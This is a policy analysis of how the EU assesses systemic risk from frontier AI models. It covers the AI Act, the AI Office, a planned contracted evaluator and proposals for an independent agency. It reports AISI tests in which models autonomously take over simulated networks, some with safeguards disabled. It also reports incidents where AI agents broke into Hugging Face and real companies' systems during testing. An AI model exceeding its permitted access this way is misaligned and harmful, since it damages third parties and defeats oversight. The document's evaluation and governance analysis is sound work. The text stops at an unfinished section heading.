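# A European body to assess frontier AI risks, and how it would work with national cybersecurity agencies

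## What systemic AI risk means and who handles it in the EU

The European Union regulates the most capable AI models through the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers train them on very large amounts of data, and other companies can build them into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because lawmakers judged that these models pose "systemic risk", the legal term for the danger that their misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm.

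The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this chapter through a department called the AI Office. Enforcement depends on knowing what a model can do, and the EU has not decided who should assess that. Britain has a public institute for this work, but the EU does not, and officials, researchers and campaigners disagree about what it should have instead. The cybersecurity agencies have a stake in the decision because the newest models' dangerous abilities include breaking into computer networks.

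### The legal definition and the models it covers

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions, and the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the definition in a note. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, public security, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on the model and on to their customers.

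A model that let people with little training break into hospital networks across the continent would pose a systemic risk in this sense. A hospital that sets up a chatbot badly and leaks patient records has a serious problem, but not a systemic one. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show they meet their duties, names four systemic risks that they must always assess. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) lists them as cyber offence, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model.

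Under Article 51, a model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured with suitable technical tools, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for designation include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office.

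Measuring capabilities takes time, so lawmakers added a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

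training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the line after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left this threshold unchanged. The European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives the figure as 10^25. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve.

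Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above the threshold can challenge the presumption by trying to show, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date.

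Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, and Vanschoren doubts that even direct measures of capability are enough. A model with middling general scores may still be good at helping with a cyberattack, and an advanced model is not necessarily dangerous. Vanschoren would add benchmarks that test directly for harmful behaviour, and would reserve the most expensive tests for models that pass a capability threshold or will be used in high-risk fields. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published this as an outside expert's view and did not adopt it. The argument still matters for the Commission's power of designation, because officials would need test results to designate a model below the computing threshold on the basis of its capabilities.

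### What providers must do

Article 55 puts four duties on the providers of these models, in addition to the documentation and copyright duties that apply to every general-purpose model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the legal text. In plainer terms, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm
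- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against cyberattack.

The provider must also notify the European Commission that it has such a model, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

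Responsibility for all of this falls first on the company that made the model, which tests its own product and needs no official approval before release. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where EU law does not usually leave the decision to release a product to the manufacturer. Even within the AI Act, systems for high-risk uses such as recruitment must pass a conformity assessment before going on the market. Farrell, who works at the think tank Pour Demain, wants similar authorisation for models with systemic risk. For now, the closest thing to an outside check before release is in the Code of Practice, under which providers also use qualified independent evaluators and pass any reports to the AI Office.

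### What an evaluation involves: a 32-step network attack

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Vanschoren calls cybersecurity testing quite mature but says testing for harmful manipulation is at an early stage. One of the best-known cyber tests comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

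AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". These check particular skills in isolation. A real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute built a simulated company network and called it The Last Ones. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the attack has 32 steps and runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The network has four sections and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours, as it explained in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

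The starting conditions affect what the score means. The testers instruct the model to attack and place it inside the network, as if it had already broken in. The people who built the network also planted its weaknesses, arranged so that each step leads to the next. The model works alone, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. A run of that length cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. To succeed, the model must complete all 32 steps. Results vary between attempts, so AISI typically runs the test ten times and reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete takeovers.

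Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, taking over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

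The newer version is probably more capable. With only ten attempts, the difference between three and six successes could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to complete. This is awkward for any regulator because both versions had the same name, and testing one before release would not have shown what the other could do.

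Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did less well. The strongest that AISI tested for its July analysis, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. AISI put the gap between leading open and closed models at four to seven months across its cyber tests, though it regards simulated networks such as The Last Ones as weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks. Authorities therefore have little time before open models match what the leading closed models can do now. An order to withdraw an open model from the market cannot recover the copies people have already downloaded.

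The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say how the model would perform against well-defended networks.

By December the AI Security Institute had a harder test, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to a takeover. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

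The testers got those figures after switching off the model's cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do, but much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do with the version on sale, because AISI did not test that version here.

### Five tasks that the debate often runs together

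The Zero Energy result is a measurement, and other people have to decide what to do about it. Measuring and deciding involve at least five separate tasks, though people debating a European institute often treat them as one job.

Testing a model means finding out what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Testers must be able to build a realistic network, run the model properly and notice when a mistake in the set-up has made the task easier. Their work produces a finding, such as 12 takeovers in 12 runs.

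To judge whether the risk is acceptable, somebody has to weigh that finding against the safeguards on the public version, who will have access, and how much the model could help defenders. Two officials could accept every number in AISI's report and still disagree about whether OpenAI should release the model.

When an authority enforces the law, it turns a judgement into an order with legal consequences. It needs the legal power to act, must hear the company's side, and may have to defend its evidence in court.

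Advising governments carries no such force but can be much faster. Farrell writes that AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and the British government sent business leaders an open letter two days later. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

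Responding to attacks begins when somebody has broken in. Responders have to trace the intruder, contain the damage, restore systems and warn other likely targets, whether or not the attacker used AI.

Britain's institute tests models and advises, but it cannot order companies to do anything. Farrell points out that it relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models. A call for "a European AISI" could therefore mean a body of that kind or one that could also compel companies to cooperate.

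### Who performs these tasks in the EU today

**The AI Office** enforces the rules. It also reviews providers' judgements about their own models, assessing whether they have identified the risks and taken adequate measures. It may test models itself, and it develops methods for doing so. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff, but they also work on innovation policy, health and robotics, and only one of the office's six units is called "AI Safety".

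**The AI Board** brings together representatives of the member states. It advises on policy and coordinates the national authorities that apply the AI Act, but it does not test models or enforce the rules on them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board adopted rules for an elected chair with a two-year term at its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026.

**ENISA**, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, advises and supports member states and EU bodies but does not command the national agencies. It issues guidance on AI-powered threats and is responsible for the EU's database of software vulnerabilities.

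**Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs)** respond to cybersecurity incidents. Each member state has at least one, and the teams exchange information and help one another through an EU network.

**The national cybersecurity agencies**, such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI, advise their governments and supervise the security of critical sectors, such as energy and health, under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. In Germany and France, the national incident response team is part of the agency. These agencies enforce cybersecurity law against operators of power grids or hospitals, but the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

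Testing is the task for which no public body is clearly responsible. Providers do it themselves or bring in outside evaluators, and the Commission acknowledges in its Action Plan that most of the leading evaluators are outside the EU. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are due to develop a secure platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI models for defensive work, such as finding and repairing weaknesses. The Commission distinguishes this from evaluation under the AI Act, which covers the model's risks and the effectiveness of the provider's safeguards. A model could be excellent at repairing a hospital's software and still be too dangerous to release without restrictions. The Commission says the two kinds of testing also need different skills and resources.

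### The position in December 2026

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access for evaluations, restrict a model's sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were and where they affected the EU.

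Such requests depend on the companies' answers. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA objected that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for instance on evaluation results and the computing power a provider has used. The signatories are campaigning for stricter enforcement and include Farrell's employer, so the letter is not independent support for Farrell's view. Its description of the law is still accurate. The AI Office has the right to evaluate a model, but can make little use of it without people who can do for the EU what AISI did with The Last Ones.

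The EU still has no AI security institute. The Commission intends to fund an EU testing organisation to support the AI Office, through a call due in 2027. Other proposals would give the work to an independent EU agency, a network of national institutes, or a scientific panel that would advise but not enforce.

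## The Commission's plan for an AI Office backed by a contracted evaluator

The European Commission wants a separate organisation, set up with EU support, to test models while the AI Office continues to enforce the AI Act. It aims to remedy the shortage of testers without changing the law or creating a new regulator. The Commission proposed this in its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence on 7 July 2026, less than four weeks before its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. The Commission calls the organisation an "EU evaluation capacity" and expects it to start work in 2027.

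### The Commission's case

The Commission maintains that the EU already has the laws it needs. Its press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), called the legal framework fit to deal with cybersecurity in an age of emerging technology. According to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the Commission considers the AI Act powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks, under threat of very large fines or even bans. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in July that no new legislation would accompany the plan and that the Commission would concentrate on enforcing existing rules, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

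The Commission also has a regulator, the AI Office, and has tried to widen its remit. The Commission's original draft of the Digital Omnibus on AI, from November 2025, would have made the office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The office would also have supervised AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. In February 2026 member states were working on a compromise that would extend the office's authority but limit its enforcement powers, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Moves to Strengthen AI Watchdog While Curbing Its Powers* (2026), which drew on Euractiv's coverage. The industry groups CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope supported some centralisation because it would make enforcement more consistent for companies.

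Talks with the European Parliament followed, so the limits in the law adopted that July may differ from those in the February text. The proposal dealt with who supervises a product, but someone must also be able to test the underlying model, and the Commission sees the main weakness there.

In section 2.2 of the Action Plan, the European Commission writes that external evaluation is becoming best practice for frontier AI, as in other industries that carry risk. Most of the leading evaluators are outside the EU, so the Commission considers it urgent to have some of their expertise and infrastructure inside. In an October interview with European Newsroom, reported in InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), Virkkunen said that some models have become so powerful that they are increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing takes highly qualified specialists,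 experience and enough time.

The Commission also has a political reason. Earlier in 2026 the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later placed other restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, before withdrawing them. The Record reported that foreign nationals, including customers in the EU, lost access while the restrictions lasted. The Commission concluded that Europe should depend less on decisions made elsewhere.

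That episode supports the case for European expertise less than it first appears to, because a testing team in Paris or Tallinn would have lost access to Mythos along with everyone else. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model for evaluation, but an American company under an export ban would then have to disobey one government or the other. Training European testers deals with a shortage of skill but does not guarantee that they will have a model to test.

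### What the Action Plan promises

Under Key Action 1, the main commitment, the Commission will launch a dedicated call to support an evaluation capacity "that must include cybersecurity". It chose cybersecurity as the minimum because it believes Europe already has top-level specialists in the field and could lead in it.

The remit could be much wider. The European Commission names biology as another area where models are steadily improving and where misuse could threaten public health. The engineers who could build a simulated company network like the AI Security Institute's would not know whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work in a laboratory, so an evaluator covering both cybersecurity and biology would need virologists. It would also need secure facilities for handling dangerous information, and probably a different set of partners.

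The organisation would test what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Providers could use the results to manage their own risks, and the AI Office could use them in its supervision. The Commission also expects "early warning signals" when the testers identify a risk in cybersecurity, biotechnology or another area. It does not say who would receive a warning or how quickly. This could become a problem if the testers have a confidentiality agreement with the model's provider. A European evaluator would need advance permission to publish as quickly as Britain's institute did on Claude Mythos Preview.

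The plan gives few practical details. The Commission puts figures on other spending, such as €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity, but gives none for the evaluation capacity. It also does not specify a legal form or who may apply. The Commission does not appear to have opened the call by early December 2026.

The word "call" leaves open whether the Commission would award a grant or a contract. In a call for proposals, applicants design a project and the EU covers some or all of the cost with a grant. In a call for tenders, the Commission specifies a service and buys it under a contract. A grant would suit a university or research institute that wants to build something of its own. A contract would give the Commission more control over which models the testers examine and what they deliver.

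The eligibility rules will also determine what "European" means. The Commission could require an organisation to have its headquarters in the EU, or accept the new European office of an American or British evaluator. The second option would probably produce results sooner, because an established evaluator could bring its tests and some of its staff. But it would do less to give the Commission the independence from foreign expertise it says it wants.

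Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations. That fairly describes its legal weight, since a Commission communication is not binding. The Commission can still carry out Key Action 1 itself if it finds the money, but it cannot use the plan to make companies use the new evaluator. The plan would offer providers "a European choice", and they would be free to choose a different evaluator.

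### How a test result would reach the AI Office

The Code of Practice provides the main route. Before releasing a new model with systemic risk, a company that has signed the code must have a safety framework that covers, among other things, what triggers an evaluation, how the company will reduce risks and who is responsible, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The company then runs its own evaluations.

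Appendix 3.5 of the code also requires a company to bring in qualified, independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A company does not need them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it has looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception gives the Commission a good reason to increase the supply of evaluators, because a company can more easily say that it could not find one when there are few.

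The evaluator tests the model and writes a report. Under Measure 7.4, the company sends the AI Office any available external reports with its own Model Report, which describes the model, its risks and the measures taken against them. Officials can compare the two accounts. If the external testers found the safeguards easy to bypass and the company says they are robust, the office has grounds to ask for more information or use its stronger powers.

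The Commission adds in a footnote that the capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body". In EU product law, such a body checks whether a product meets legal requirements and can issue a certificate. Manufacturers of some products, including many medical devices, need that certificate before they can sell them. The AI evaluator's results would neither prove that a company had complied with the AI Act nor stop a release.

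If the new evaluator tested a model with its safeguards on and the model still broke into a simulated hospital network in eight of ten attempts, the company could strengthen the safeguards and ask for another test. It could also release the model and argue in its Model Report that the simulated hospital was unrealistically easy to attack. Only the AI Office could order it to do otherwise. The evaluator's influence would therefore depend on how quickly officials read the report and how willing they were to act on it.

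This route also depends on the company, which chooses the evaluator, agrees the terms of the test and forwards the report. A company that has not signed the code can try to show compliance another way. The Commission has two further ways to get a model tested, and in both it chooses the testers itself.

| Who asks for the test | Who carries it out | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| A provider following the Code of Practice | An external evaluator engaged by the provider | The provider, which sends any report to the AI Office |
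| The AI Office, through its existing contracts | Contractors specialising in particular risks | The AI Office |
| The Commission, under Article 92(3) of the AI Act | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | The Commission |

The Action Plan describes the new capacity mainly in terms of the first row, but it does not prevent the Commission from using the same organisation for the other two. That would make good use of scarce skills, but the evaluator could then test a model for OpenAI and, a few months later, help the regulator build a case against the company.

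### What the AI Office has already bought

The AI Office already pays outside specialists to help it assess models. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, invited bids for "technical assistance for AI safety" to support the office's work under Articles 89 (monitoring), 92 (evaluation) and 93 (corrective measures). The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reported that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme and that bids closed on 25 August 2025.

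The Commission divided the work into six lots:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. cyber offence
3. loss of control
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks, including harm to society and democratic processes
6. software, cloud support and methods for testing models that act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps.

Contractors on the first five lots do the same kinds of tasks, in varying amounts. They first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm, which scenarios are plausible and what test result should cause concern. They then fit existing public tests into that framework and develop new ones that only the Commission can see, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for them. The contractors also write a standard procedure and report template, and regularly brief officials on new models and incidents.

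The AI Office can order more demanding studies when it needs them. One kind is red-teaming, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards. Another is an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the first lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. SecureBio (2026) says it will use its existing Virology Capabilities Test, write new tests to fill gaps, and compare models with human experts. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar work from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

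These awards support the Commission's claim about where the expertise is. FAR.AI and SecureBio are American organisations and GovAI is British. The AI Office hired a group with few European members, among them SaferAI of Paris, to help with one of the gravest risks on its list. The awards also weaken the claim a little, because they show that the EU can buy foreign expertise when it needs it. The Commission would have to explain what a European evaluator could do that these contractors cannot. The best answer is probably that it would be more reliable, because an American contractor might have to stop work if the US government restricted the sharing of its knowledge.

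Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, won a contract on sociotechnical risks, which matches the fifth lot. It is working with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028. The cyber lot overlaps most with the new capacity, but its winner does not appear to have announced the award.

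The contractors have so far described what they intend to do, but there is little public evidence of what they have delivered. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because the Commission's private tests lose their value once they are published. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the first contracts have worked, and so whether the Commission should build on them.

The existing contractors work for the regulator, helping it check companies' claims, while the new evaluator would also work with the companies. The Commission has not explained how it would divide the work between them, although both would cover cyberattacks and could cover biology. One sensible arrangement would be for the contractors to develop tests and the new evaluator to run them, but private tests would not stay private for long if companies could pay to have their models tested on them.

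The earlier tender also shows that the 2027 date is tight. About five months passed between the bid deadline and the start of the sociotechnical project. At that pace, the Commission would have to close its new call by about July 2027 for work to begin that year. Unlike the winner of an ordinary research contract, which can begin with a workshop, a new evaluator would first have to recruit staff, secure computing power and negotiate access to models.

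### Who would pay, and whom the evaluator would serve

The Commission has not said whether companies would pay for tests. It expects the new organisation to help providers comply with the AI Act and to help the AI Office check whether they have. These aims are partly compatible, because a company and its regulator both benefit from an accurate account of what a model can do. A developer may also be more open with a tester it sees as helpful.

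A company that has set a release date would like a test that finishes on time and finds nothing serious. If the company pays the evaluator and can take its next model elsewhere, the evaluator has a reason to be accommodating. Company auditors face the same conflict of interest, which is why the law in many countries limits the other services they can sell to the firms they audit.

The AI Office has recognised the danger in its draft standards. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, a week after the Commission published the Action Plan, the office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop's report in October, says that an evaluator should be free of the provider's managerial,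 financial or operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised some concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system, including its criteria for financial and management independence.

An evaluator funded by fees from OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to meet that standard. Public funding would solve this problem but create a smaller one, since the AI Office would be assessing competing evaluators, one of which existed because of the Commission's support. The others could reasonably suspect favouritism, and the Commission might be reluctant to give the evaluator it supported a poor score.

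To avoid this, companies could pay a levy into a common fund, and the AI Office could assign an evaluator to each model, so that no company chose its own. Another body could do the scoring. The Commission has proposed neither. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invited experts to the July workshop, concerned evaluators "engaged by" providers. It expressly excluded members of the Scientific Panel and the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92(3). For now, therefore, the draft standards concern evaluators chosen by the companies themselves.

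According to the Commission's footnote, the capacity will support compliance only through its evaluations, which suggests that it would report its findings and leave the remedy to the company. If the testers also advised the company on how to redesign its safeguards, they would be judging their own advice the next time they tested the model. This is one of the easier problems to fix, since the call could rule out such advice in a sentence.

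### Whether a contract can last

Testing needs continuity because tests quickly become too easy. The AI Security Institute had to move on from The Last Ones to a harder network within eight months of the first complete takeover. Evaluators have to keep building new tests while preserving the old ones, so that they can tell whether a better result comes from an improved model or a different test. They also need staff who remember why an earlier result was misleading.

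A fixed-term contract makes this harder. The current contractors have about three years. If another consortium wins the next competition, the Commission may keep the tests and reports, but the people who know how to run the tests will leave with the old contractor. Staff may start looking for other jobs well before the contract ends, and AI companies will be among those trying to hire them.

The timing adds to the problem because the EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027, the year the new organisation is due to start. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that member states were still discussing the 2028 to 2034 budget in October. The Commission could commit money from the current budget to the first years of work, but it cannot yet promise funding after that.

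Contracts have advantages. The AI Office can replace a contractor that performs badly, which is much harder with a public agency. It can hire a virologist for one study and a network specialist for the next, as the FAR.AI consortium shows on a small scale. The Commission can also launch a call within its existing powers, whereas creating an EU agency would take legislation. Contracting may be the only realistic way to start an organisation that should be running in 2027. A longer grant with regular reviews, and a rule that tests and data pass to any successor, would reduce the risk.

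### Voss and Virkkunen on enforcement

In the autumn of 2026 the argument shifted to whether the Commission was using the powers it had. After a series of hacking incidents involving AI, including the break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Axel Voss accused the Commission of failing to keep up. Voss is a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. According to a POLITICO report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), he said that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. He also complained that the Commission had neglected the question of who is legally liable when AI causes harm.

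Virkkunen gave the opposite view in an interview published on 9 October, saying that Europe was "well equipped" to deal with the safety of very capable models because the AI Act was in place and covered their whole life cycle. The News International does not present this as a reply to Voss. Virkkunen was defending the rules, while Voss's main complaint was about how the Commission applied them. Both would be right if the law were good but too few people were available to enforce it, which would also be an argument for the evaluation capacity.

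Voss's criticism came only about two months after the Commission's powers took effect, which is early to judge a regulator. Euronews reported in mid-October, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the incidents at AI companies were the first test of enforcement. They also raise doubts about the law itself. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how the Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face break-in, according to a New York Times investigation that Uuk summarises. Google then disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts are questioning how far the EU's powers extend in such cases.

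Virkkunen's claim about the whole life cycle has some basis, because the duties in Article 55 extend to a model's development. Those duties are harder to apply to a model that has never been on the market. Until a court or the Commission settles where the exemption ends, a company can argue that an accident in its laboratory falls outside the Act, even if it damages someone else's network.

The planned evaluator would do little about this if it saw models only shortly before release. It could also cause an accident itself. OpenAI's agents and Google's model escaped during cybersecurity tests run by companies with far more experience than a new European organisation would have. The call should require strict isolation of the test systems, and someone other than the evaluator should check that isolation.

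The AI Office is considering a form of testing that would give evaluators more access to companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators have long-term access, much like an employee's, to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents. The evaluators might see the company's incident records and models it uses only internally. They could notice an experiment going wrong months before there was a product to evaluate.

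The evaluators would also be more likely to adopt the company's point of view. The AI Office asks whether they should rotate and observe cooling-off periods, what they could publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. It has not decided who would grade them, but suggests that a regulator such as itself might.

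## The case for an independent EU agency for AI

Under its own plan, the Commission would keep enforcing the AI Act and also choose which testing organisation to support. Supporters of an independent agency want to move some or all of this work to a body with its own legal personality, budget and staff. Legal personality means the body can hire people, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. EU law would set its tasks, but the Commission could not tell it what to conclude.

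### Parliament's attempt in 2022

The Commission's original draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, left enforcement mainly to national authorities, with a European AI Board to coordinate them. In November 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the co-rapporteurs who led the European Parliament's work on the bill, proposed replacing the board with an "AI Office". This would have been little short of a new EU agency, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs Push for New Office to Enforce the EU’s AI Rulebook*, which summarises a Euractiv report. The office would have been independent but accountable to Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Its tasks would have included supporting enforcement and settling disputes, as Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* explains.

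The proposal had little to do with frontier AI, and nobody was yet asking for a team that could run a simulated cyberattack. The Commission's draft contained no rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only that month. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, welcomed the idea in *The case for an EU AI Agency*, but wanted the agency also to train national authorities, rule on technical standards and help small firms find funding.

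Conservative members of Parliament and some governments had resisted earlier ideas for an AI enforcement agency. By February 2023 the co-rapporteurs had reduced the proposed AI Office's role after feedback from colleagues, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported. Parliament's negotiating position that June still described an independent EU body with its own legal personality, according to Holistic AI's *European Artificial Intelligence Office Established*. After negotiations with governments, the AI Office became part of the Commission.

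Money and power probably explain most of why the EU has no independent AI agency. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Brussels and the national capitals have been reluctant to give up regulatory powers, and that governments have not wanted to pay for an expensive new body. The Commission could also act faster alone. It created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before lawmakers had formally adopted the AI Act. Member states resisted even this cheaper option, questioning the plan to hire about 100 people with money moved from the Digital Europe Programme, according to meeting minutes cited in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024).

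The choice left the supervisor inside an institution with more than one aim. The European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* describes the AI Act as one of several measures with a "twin objective" of promoting the use of AI and addressing its risks. Officials who find a dangerous flaw in a popular model therefore work for people who also want European companies to adopt such models quickly.

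### What an agency could add to the AI Office

In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency* (2025), Georgios Pavlidis, a legal scholar at Neapolis University Pafos in Cyprus, calls the AI Act an important step but thinks the EU still needs a stronger body. He argues that an agency could make policy more coherent, improve the EU's ability to assess risks and strengthen international cooperation. It would also serve the EU's aim of "digital and technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on technology that others control.

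*Guardians of the Digital Frontier* (Pavlidis, 2024), a working paper written before lawmakers finalised the Act, suggests that the agency could divide work with national authorities as banking supervisors do. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has supervised the banks that matter most to the financial system, while national authorities have supervised the rest. An AI agency would likewise supervise high-risk companies directly and help national authorities apply the same standards to everyone else. Pavlidis fears that companies would otherwise seek out the most lenient national supervisor, and that countries would compete to be lenient.

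That argument is much stronger for recruitment software than for frontier AI. A company selling a hiring tool may deal with different authorities in Poland and Portugal, but the Commission, through its AI Office, already supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. OpenAI cannot avoid its supervision by moving its European headquarters to another member state. For the most capable models, the case for an agency has to rest on better risk assessment or on independence from the Commission.

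Risk assessment is a reasonable ground for creating the agency. A permanent body could keep the same testers for years and build up a private collection of tests, which is difficult with three-year contracts. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's unit for models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as "thinner still". An agency would have to recruit its testers from the same small group of people.

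Sovereignty is harder to turn into a practical benefit. Pavlidis warns in a working paper of industrial espionage and of relying too heavily on foreign suppliers. A public agency would keep expertise in Europe, as would the Commission's planned evaluator, but either could still lose access to American models if the US banned their export.

Pavlidis takes seriously the fear that a new body would weaken national sovereignty, add bureaucracy and hold back innovation. Pavlidis therefore proposes an agency that works closely with member states, adapts quickly and is open about what it does. These aims are sensible, but requiring the agency to adapt quickly in its founding law would not ensure that it does.

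### Whether trade pressure distorts enforcement

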